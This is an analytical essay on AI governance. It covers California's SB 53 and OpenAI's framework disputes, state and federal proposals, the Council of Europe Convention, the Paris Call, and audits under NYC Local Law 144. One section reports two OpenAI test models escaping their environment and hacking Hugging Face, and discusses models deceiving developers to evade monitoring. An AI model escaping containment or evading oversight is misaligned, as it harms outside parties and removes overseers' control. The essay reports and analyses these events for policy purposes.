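New York's legislature first passed a version with compulsory audits, but the final text has none. Governor Kathy Hochul had complained that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final law instead gives rulemaking and enforcement powers to the state's financial regulator. This could be the most important difference among the three, because a regulator that can write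 rules may be able to demand more precise frameworks without a new statute. The penalty figures for New York come from a compliance vendor's guide, Braidwood (2026).

Illinois was the first state to require audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor must be competent in frontier safety and have no financial interest in the developer, and that the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor reports on whether the developer substantially complied with its framework or departed from it. Zimmermann (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill.

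The audits have two weaknesses. First, the developer sends the state only a redacted report, and DLA Piper (2026) finds no provision that explicitly entitles any state body to the full report. Second, *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that the auditors test companies against the companies' own standards. An auditor could therefore report that a developer skipped a test it had promised, but has no mandate to fail a developer because the promised test was poor.

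### The missing risk tiers

A dispute over OpenAI shows how SB 53's central duty works without an auditor. In May 2026, OpenAI published the document the law requires, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, report that OpenAI committed to assessing every new model in all four categories and assigning it a tier from one to three in each. Each tier requires particular safeguards.

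OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The safety reports for these models contained no tiers. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged in September that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied. It had tested the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and had given Astra that document's highest rating for cyber risk. The company called that framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with legal requirements.

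This reply is somewhat persuasive on cyber risk, where OpenAI could argue that it did essentially the same work under another name. It is weaker on loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess, according to the Midas Project. If the newer document is the framework that binds OpenAI, the company appears to have promised a tier without publishing one. If the older document is the binding one, OpenAI has to explain how it covers models that evade their developer's control, which the Act lists as a catastrophic risk.

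OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately, which would answer the charge that it ignored its framework. But the Act also requires a developer to publish a summary of its assessments and their results when it releases a model. The developer can redact trade secrets or security details from that summary, but normally has to describe the kind of information it removed and explain why. The June preview may be a separate case, since giving outsiders a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count as a release under the Act.

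The six questions give the following answers:

| Question | Answer in this dispute |
|---|---|
| Who owes it? | OpenAI, as a large frontier developer |
| What exactly do they owe? | A tier in four categories for each new model, and a published summary of the results |
| What would show a breach? | Proof that OpenAI assigned no tiers, or left the results out of its reports |
| Who may inspect that evidence? | Anyone can read the public reports; the attorney general would need general investigative powers to get internal files |
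| What follows a breach? | A civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| Who can set enforcement in motion? | Only the attorney general |

The first three answers are better than those for most voluntary promises. The Midas Project, a small non-profit, could identify a specific omission by comparing two sets of public documents. But it can't take the case to court, so a penalty depends on whether the attorney general decides to sue. The maximum penalty is also uncertain, because the Act doesn't explain how to count violations. Counting the three deficient releases would put the maximum at $3 million, while counting the twelve missing tiers could raise it to $12 million.

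In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company rated a high cyber risk, without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the company had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also operate independently for long periods. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks, so a developer can write an unclear promise and then argue for the reading that suits it.

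### The escape that nobody had to report

In July 2026 two models that OpenAI was testing internally broke out of their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed this itself. Californian officials said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

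The reason lies in the Act's definition of a critical safety incident, which has four parts:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

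The third part describes what happened at OpenAI quite well, except that it requires an injury, and a break-in at a software company exposes data but doesn't usually injure anyone. The second part would require dozens of casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The fourth requires no injury and arguably applied, but somebody would have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI and that the test wasn't designed to provoke deception. The legislature had widened this gap in 2025 with late amendments that limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm.

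OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, which it would define as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

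The new definition would matter more than the extension to earlier stages of development. SB 53 already covers some internal incidents, since a report must state whether internal use was involved, but the existing definition requires injury. OpenAI's wording covers conduct that *could* do damage, so it would probably have covered the July break-in. It is still narrow, and would not cover a model that disabled its own developer's monitoring without touching another organisation's data.

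Wiener argued that Newsom should have accepted SB 1047 instead of insisting on a narrower law. That bill would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. People could still have disputed whether the break-in increased the risk of a harm on that scale, but OpenAI would have found it much harder to conclude that it owed no report.

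### The incentive to promise little

Suppose a state applied the same design to hiring software. One vendor promises in its framework to suspend its tool if the selection rate for women falls below 90% of the rate for men. A rival promises to "monitor outcomes and respond appropriately". Both tools then select women at 76% of the rate for men, and neither vendor does anything. Only the first vendor has clearly broken the law, although applicants fared equally badly with both. The first vendor's lawyers would have good reason to advise copying the rival's wording the next year.

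SB 53 does little to stop this. A developer that weakens its framework must publish a justification, but no official has to accept it. The 30-day period also seems to let a developer change a rule on the day that rule would have blocked a release and announce the change weeks later. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project calls the standards that companies write for themselves largely inadequate.

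Developers do have some reasons not to weaken their frameworks. A framework must address all ten subjects, so a developer can't simply omit its thresholds. The EU's code of practice also commits OpenAI to assessing the same four dangers, so it would still have to assess any danger it dropped from its Californian framework. And a company with an unusually empty framework would attract attention from customers and legislators.

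Audits like those in Illinois could strengthen the incentive to avoid precise promises, because an auditor would be more likely to notice when a company broke one. The obvious remedy is a minimum standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposes in its August 2026 framework that the federal government set binding standards for companies' frameworks on a fixed cycle, examine developers itself and penalise those that fall short. Regulators would then face the same delays and disagreements over thresholds as Europe's standards committees. A simpler way for a legislature to reduce the problem would be to let companies choose their own numbers but require every framework to state a measure, a threshold and what the company will do if the threshold is crossed.

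### The federal position in December 2026

The federal government has put much of its effort into stopping states from regulating AI. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling for the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also set out possible limits on federal money for states with "onerous" AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and six months later some states were regulating AI more, as Levy (2026) describes in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*.

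The administration grew more concerned about the most capable models in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities. CSIS reports that a senior White House official then spoke of requiring proof of safety before release. The executive order that followed in June created only a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to models before launch. Five developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) have agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests such models. The government also has binding export controls, which it used on 12 June to block foreigners' access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. It lifted the block after Anthropic added safeguards.

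Congress could replace the state laws, but had not done so by December. The main proposals differ in what they would put in their place:

- OpenAI published a blueprint in June for what it calls "reverse federalism". As the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) explains, Congress would write the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws into a federal statute and then override the states.
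- The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, provides for independent audits.
- The FRONTIER Act would override the three state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting, but leave general law and rules for deployers alone. Critics of its text point out that if a court struck down the new federal duties, the override could survive without them.
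- Senator Maria Cantwell has put forward a framework of her own. Responding to it, Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues for the libertarian Cato Institute that a federal law is worth having only if it replaces the costly patchwork of state rules.

A single rulebook would be cheaper for developers to follow than three, but creating one doesn't require overriding state law. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) points out that all three states already let a developer meet some duties by following an equivalent or stricter federal rule. California and New York allow this only for incident reports, while Illinois also allows it for frameworks and audits. Any bill must also get past the president. Members of the Congress elected in November want stricter rules, but Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a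 Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the administration still prefers light regulation and could veto them.

The most demanding proposal comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a federal law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and place evaluators inside the laboratories. The government could block dangerous training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can afford resident evaluators more easily than a new rival can. But the government could block Anthropic's training too, and Anthropic couldn't avoid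 this by rewriting its own framework.

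## Treaties and declarations between states

A federal law like the one Amodei proposes would bind developers in the United States but not their rivals abroad. Binding those rivals too would require an agreement between governments. By December 2026 there was one treaty on AI, which had not entered into force, a new declaration signed in Paris, and two proposals that still had no text.

### Who owes a duty under a treaty

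A state that joins a treaty normally owes its duties to the other states that have joined. The hiring tool's vendor has no new duties until a legislature turns the treaty's commitments into domestic law. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with an EU regulation such as the AI Act, which binds companies directly and which individuals can rely on in national courts. The OECD and UNESCO principles also address governments but do not bind them.

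In the United Kingdom, the government can ratify a treaty, but the courts can't apply it to a private dispute until Parliament legislates. If Parliament never does, the country has breached its obligations to the other parties, and a rejected job applicant still has no claim against the employer under the treaty. The other parties can complain, but they usually have no court to take the case to, and the country usually faces no fine. The EU is unusual because its Court of Justice can fine member governments that fail to carry out EU law.

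### The Council of Europe's Convention

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU and best known for the European Court of Human Rights. It adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law in May 2024 and opened it for signature by European and non-European countries that September.

The Convention contains seven principles: human dignity and individual autonomy; transparency and oversight; accountability and responsibility; equality and non-discrimination; privacy; reliability; and safe innovation. Most of them could have come from the catalogues of the 2010s, but the Convention requires states to "adopt or maintain" measures to give effect to most of them. The word "maintain" allows a government that considers its existing laws sufficient to join without passing new ones. The principle on reliability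 is weaker than most of the others, because states need only take measures "as appropriate" to promote it.

Other articles are more useful to people harmed by a system. If a system could significantly affect human rights, a state must ensure that people get enough information to contest decisions based on it and have an effective way to complain to an authority. The state must also ensure that risks are assessed and reduced throughout a system's life, consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban, and give an independent body the power and resources to oversee compliance.

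The Convention applies in full to public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf, so it would cover a recruitment agency that runs the hiring tool for a city council. For all other private companies, a state must "address" the risks, either by applying the Convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". The state must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it can change the declaration later.

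The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records three declarations so far. Norway will apply the Convention's principles and obligations to private companies, and the EU will do the same through the AI Act. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures but didn't specify them. If all three carried out their declarations, a job applicant rejected by a supermarket using AI in Oslo could expect the Convention's protections, while an applicant's protection in Kyiv would depend on which measures the government chose.

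Because of the EU's declaration, the treaty adds little for a private employer in Denmark, whose duties already come from the AI Act. The treaty could still make the Act harder to repeal, since the EU would then need another way to meet its commitments.

The Convention also has large exceptions. States don't have to apply it to activities related to protecting their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law. National defence and most research on systems not yet available for use are outside its scope. The security exception is the most troubling, because each government judges for itself what relates to its security, and the Convention assigns no outside body to check. A police force that bought software to rank people as security threats might never have to explain it under the treaty.

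Follow-up consists mainly of reports. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each state must report to a Conference of the Parties, made up of the states themselves, on what it has done. States are to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The European Court of Human Rights has no jurisdiction over the Convention, though someone can still complain to it that a government's use of AI violated the older European Convention on Human Rights. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, warned that the draft's provisions were so general that states would apply them differently.

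### One ratification out of five

On 23 October 2026 the Convention had 21 signatories (20 states and the EU), but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. Signing commits a state to little beyond not undermining the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join. According to the Council of Europe, the Convention enters into force once five signatories, including at least three Council member states, have ratified it and a further three months have passed. The EU isn't a member, so its ratification counts only towards the five.

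At least four more ratifications were therefore needed. Even if all four had arrived the next day, the waiting period would have lasted until 1 February 2027, so the Convention is not in force and no state has to apply it yet. The first national reports can't fall due before 2029. The United States signed the Convention in September 2024. Two years later, when 20 countries called for stronger oversight of AI during the UN General Assembly, the US government was rejecting any push to regulate it, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). American ratification therefore looks unlikely for now.

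### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security took far less time. French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting on 9 November 2026, and the signatories published their declaration the same day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives the first list of signatories, with six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one of the companies, Sakana AI.

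The wording differs too. The Canadian version calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also include verification. Canada noted that the statement was still being updated. States can't quietly edit a treaty like this after signing it. Anyone who wants to hold a signatory to the Paris Call first has to establish which version it signed.

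Companies signed alongside governments, so some of the promises come directly from developers rather than through legislation. The developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to support testing by independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that allows no outside testing could argue that refusing it is consistent with its existing practice.

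The Paris Call's promise on shutdown is firmer because it is not qualified by "where appropriate". Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down any model operations within their control, including during training and internal use. California's failed SB 1047 would have made a similar ability compulsory, but under the Paris Call nobody can require developers to demonstrate these mechanisms.

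Signatories also promise strict compliance with the safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which means little in a country whose authorities have done neither. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperation on serious incidents would help.

The Paris Call sets no deadlines. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that it also sets no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks means of enforcement. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

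The table puts the six questions to both texts, treating the Convention as if it were already in force.

| Question | Convention | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes it? | Each state that has joined, and the EU | The governments and companies that signed |
| What exactly do they owe? | Laws or other measures that give effect to the principles, with a choice of method for private companies | Mostly cooperation; from developers, disclosure of risks and a means of shutdown |
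| What would show a breach? | A missing report or oversight body, or no way for people to complain | A developer with no means of shutdown; for outside testing, almost nothing |
| Who may inspect that evidence? | The other parties, through national reports; each state's own oversight body | Nobody in particular, though signatories agree to publish non-sensitive test results |
| What follows a breach? | Negotiation and embarrassment | Embarrassment |
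| Who can set enforcement in motion? | Another party | Nobody |

The Convention is better than the Paris Call on nearly every question, but it does not bind any state yet. The Paris Call's signatories have already made their promises, which cover some of the companies that build the most capable models.

### A global framework and a stability board

On 23 November, two weeks after the Paris meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke at the close of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged all member states to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. He also wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses. AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)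 reports that he suggested they start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

The summit's Call to Action also asked for more investment in building AI capacity in the Global South. Participants proposed shared regional pools of processors to give every country a basic level of computing power. This could matter for enforcement because a government without computing power or trained staff would struggle to check a foreign developer's claims about its model.

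A one-year deadline is very ambitious for a body with 193 members, and Guterres won't be there to press for it. He leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

Canada has proposed a smaller and more technical body, a Technology Stability Board, which its AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed with G7 counterparts in September. The board would evaluate AI models before their release (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney has suggested modelling it on the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries created in 2009 after the financial crisis and which he chaired for seven years. An open letter that Uuk describes asks the EU to support the Canadian proposal. On 3 December, Solomon was still arguing that governments needed to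 set up the board very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

The comparison with finance is helpful but incomplete, because the Financial Stability Board does not inspect banks itself. Its charter creates no legal rights or obligations. Its members review one another's rules and publish the results, while national supervisors, who have legal powers over banks, inspect them. A board that evaluated AI models itself would be doing the supervisors' job. It would need access to unreleased models, which developers would have to grant voluntarily or national laws would have to require. It could delay a release only if some government gave its findings legal effect.

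### Whether weak agreements lead to strong ones

Supporters think declarations like the Paris Call prepare the way for binding rules. They argue that governments that can't yet agree on limits can agree on what to measure and whom to call after an incident, and add limits later.

The treaties to protect the ozone layer are probably the best precedent. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, states promised to cooperate on research and take "appropriate measures", but set no limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals suspected of damaging the ozone layer. Two and a half years later, the Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments turned the cuts into a complete phase-out. In 2022, a UN-backed scientific panel found that countries had phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances, and expected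 ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by around 2040.

The opposing view is that a weak agreement takes the place of a strong one. A government that has signed something can tell voters it has acted, and a company can cite its signature as a reason not to legislate. Good compliance doesn't refute this. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states often keep their treaties because they choose ones that require little more than they would have done anyway. For example, a government could join the AI Convention, declare that its existing law is an "appropriate measure" for private companies, and report full compliance two years later.

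The ozone case doesn't settle the argument, because the Vienna Convention benefited from several favourable circumstances. Two months after its adoption, British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced its support for international limits in 1986. Officials could also measure CFCs in tonnes, but there is no agreed unit for the danger of an AI model. The nearest substitute is the computing power used in training, which both the EU and California use to decide which developers to regulate.

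AI has a small precedent of its own in California's SB 53, which turned voluntary safety frameworks into a legal duty. This supports the optimists, but the law lets companies choose their own thresholds. A weak agreement can therefore lead to a binding law and still make that law weaker than it might have been.

Two features of the ozone agreements are worth copying. The conference that adopted the Vienna Convention also asked for negotiations on a CFC protocol, to conclude in 1987 if possible, so governments had a date to work towards. The Paris Call could have included a similar date for agreeing on rules for outside testing. The Montreal Protocol gave countries a reason to join by restricting CFC trade with those that stayed out, whereas the United States and China lose no trade by staying out of the Paris Call.

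## Checking whether the duty is kept

The Paris Call left rules on outside testing for later. Those rules would have to specify who does the testing and what the testers may see. The same questions arise for duties that already bind companies. If only the vendor's staff can see a hiring tool's selection rates, the vendor could miss an agreed threshold for years without anyone else knowing.

### Who can check and what they need to see

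The table lists the possible checkers, roughly from least to most independent of the provider.

| Checker | Who chooses and pays | What they can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| The provider itself | The provider | Everything |
| A hired auditor | The provider, or an employer that uses the system | Whatever the client hands over |
| An accredited body | The provider, from bodies the state has approved | Documents and test data; the model itself if necessary |
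| A regulator | The state | Whatever the law lets it demand |
| Outside researchers | Universities, charities, news organisations | Published documents and any outputs they can obtain |

The more independent reviewers are of the provider, the less access they usually have. The provider's staff can see every log but have a reason to overlook faults, while a university researcher without that conflict of interest may see almost nothing. A regulator can have both independence and access, provided it employs people who can assess a technical file.

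Each kind of access would reveal different faults in the hiring tool:

- *Documents* show whether the vendor tested the tool on people with gaps in their employment. They don't show whether the test report is accurate.
- *Outputs* let a checker submit test applications and compare the scores. A fault that appears only in applications nobody thought to submit will go unnoticed.
- *Internals*, meaning the code, the training data and the model's weights, can reveal a cause, such as training on the decisions of managers who used to reject carers.
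- *Staff* can explain which tests the team dropped and what happened to a colleague's warning.

Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors can't examine a model rigorously from its outputs alone. An auditor who has the weights can calculate which inputs are likely to make a model fail, instead of guessing them. They can also retrain the model slightly to find out whether it still has a dangerous ability that its developer trained it not to display.

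### Conformity assessment under the AI Act

Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, a provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, which confirms that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. Some systems need a *notified body* for this assessment, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved. Most of the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, do not need one.

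| High-risk system | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring and most other Annex III uses | The provider |
| Biometric systems, if the provider fully follows harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometric systems, if it doesn't or the standards don't exist | A notified body |
| AI in products such as medical devices | Normally the notified body that checks the product |

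The hiring tool's vendor therefore assesses itself. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, compares the technical file with the rules for high-risk systems, and confirms that its development process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match the file. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. An employer that sees the mark knows that the vendor has vouched for the tool, but can't assume that anyone else has examined it.

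According to the preamble, outside assessment should be limited at first because the bodies that certify products have little experience with these risks. The European Commission can extend it to hiring tools later. National authorities can also investigate a system already on sale, which for most hiring tools would be the first outside check under the Act. They can demand the system's documentation and datasets, and its source code if they need it to judge compliance and other methods have failed.

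A notified body that mainly reads what the manufacturer gives it can also miss a deliberate fraud. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that for years secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records, although they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply.

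### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires audits of some hiring software, since July 2023. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice.

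The audit must include impact ratios for sex, race and combinations of the two. An impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. The auditor can't work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either, but one of them normally pays the fee. The city doesn't approve auditors. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules also don't specify how the auditor gets access to the tool or what evidence to collect.

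The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.76 would have to publish that figure and could then keep using the tool, subject to ordinary discrimination law.

The employer also decides whether the law applies. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The law firm Fisher Phillips advises that employers fall outside the law if human managers keep the predominant role. Two employers could give applicants the same scores from the same tool, and only one would need an audit. An applicant can't tell which one, because that depends on how recruiters weigh the score.

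### Why a missing audit proves nothing

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the audits in autumn 2023. The students searched employers' websites and job advertisements as an applicant might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the rates may differ for warehouses or restaurants.

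Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing audit or notice, and several are lawful, so these figures don't necessarily show mass disobedience. An employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool isn't covered. It may have sent its notices by email, which the law allows, or posted the documents somewhere the students didn't look. An employer would be in breach if it had never heard of the law, was still looking for an auditor, or was withholding a bad result. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some employers stopped using the tools altogether, which also leaves no audit to find.

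Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Eighteen audits would mean 90% compliance if the law covered only 20 of the 391 employers, but 6% if it covered 300. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of them the law covers. When the researchers contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them.

The city could largely solve this problem by requiring every employer that scores applicants with software to file either an audit or a signed statement explaining why it is exempt. An employer that used the software and filed neither would be in breach. The AI Act's registration duty for exempt systems works similarly. Someone would still have to check that the statements were true, but would have a list to start from.

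### What the published audits leave out

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, published in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues had found only nine of 386 ratios below 0.8, but they counted individual ratios rather than audits, and one audit contains many ratios.

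Both counts may make the tools look better than they are. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market have ratios below 0.8, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Employers have a good reason to withhold an audit, because a low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue.

Missing data make the published ratios less certain. Suppose an audit shows that a tool selected 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.8, but that it also scored 50 people whose sex nobody recorded. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 40 out of 150 and the ratio would be 0.53. Gerchick and colleagues made this worst-case calculation for the audits that disclosed how many people were missing, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They consider it unlikely that the missing people all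 belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing people were spread across groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the figure was 28%.

An audit can also follow the rules and measure the wrong thing. For tools that give scores, the city's rules require auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 52% of group A and 47% of group B score above it, a ratio of about 0.9. If the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, and this includes 12% of group A and 7% of group B, the ratio of interview rates, which is what matters to applicants, is below 0.6.

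An employer may also rely on pooled data from other companies that use the same tool, even if those companies hire for different jobs. This can hide a problem in one occupation. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study of tools that can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role. Some auditors used invented test data instead. In at least one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the audit did not measure how the tool treats real people.

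### The comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the main figures. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The staff also made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

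The 17 problems were not proven violations, but the difference between 17 and one is too large for strictness alone to explain. The department hadn't used its own formal investigation procedure or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025), the commissioner at the time, explained to the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to fill that gap. She also said it had received few complaints, but that is weak evidence that employers complied, since most test calls were misrouted and applicants rarely know that software scored them.

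The department agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the comptroller concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it.

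Enforcement may be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division, and that its priorities include algorithmic decisions. The law firms that write about these changes have an interest in predicting stricter enforcement, as does Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI. The law firms sell compliance advice, and DCI carried out about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues studied.

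### Judging 480 incidents from public records

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, looked for signs of compliance in a much wider range of cases. They took 480 failures from 2020 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and compared them with the AI Act, the NIST framework and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Software searched the reports for keywords, such as those for recalls and shutdowns, and classified each incident.

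| Provision | Result |
|---|---|
| AI Act, monitoring after sale | No evidence in 77.1% of incidents |
| AI Act, reporting of serious incidents | No evidence in 82.9% of the incidents judged relevant |
| NIST, withdrawing a faulty system | Some recall, suspension or removal in 57.5% |
| GDPR overall | Too little evidence to judge 92.2% of the 219 relevant incidents |

The 77.1% does not measure how often the law was broken. The AI Act requires monitoring after sale only for high-risk systems on the EU market, and those rules don't start to apply until December 2027. The percentage covers all 480 incidents, including those outside the EU and those involving systems that will never count as high-risk. The NIST framework is voluntary, so failing to follow it is not a violation.

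Public records are also a poor guide to what a company does internally. A journalist describing a chatbot's bad advice has little reason to mention the developer's monitoring, and the software would then find no keywords. Nobody has checked the software's classifications against those of legal experts. The database contains only failures, so it can't show how often monitoring prevented one.

Mumtaz and colleagues put most weight on the 24 incidents that companies detected themselves. Of these, 87.5% at least partly met the AI Act's monitoring duty, compared with 5.3% of the 456 that outsiders detected. The researchers acknowledge that the group is small and that well-run companies may be better at monitoring and at everything else. A more basic problem is that their test for monitoring used how an incident came to light as one of its indicators, so incidents that companies detected themselves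 were likely to score well by definition.

The finding that outsiders detected 95% of the incidents is more useful, though the figure is probably too high because companies can fix the faults they find before anyone else hears of them. Still, journalists, users, researchers, regulators and people bringing lawsuits detected nearly all the failures that became public, and the law gives most of them no right to inspect anything.

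### Auditors who don't depend on the client

An auditor who reports bad news may not be hired again, and Illinois's ban on pay that depends on the result doesn't change that.

The best evidence for a different arrangement comes from pollution control. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire auditors to measure their emissions, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues changed the system for about half of 473 plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants polluted less.

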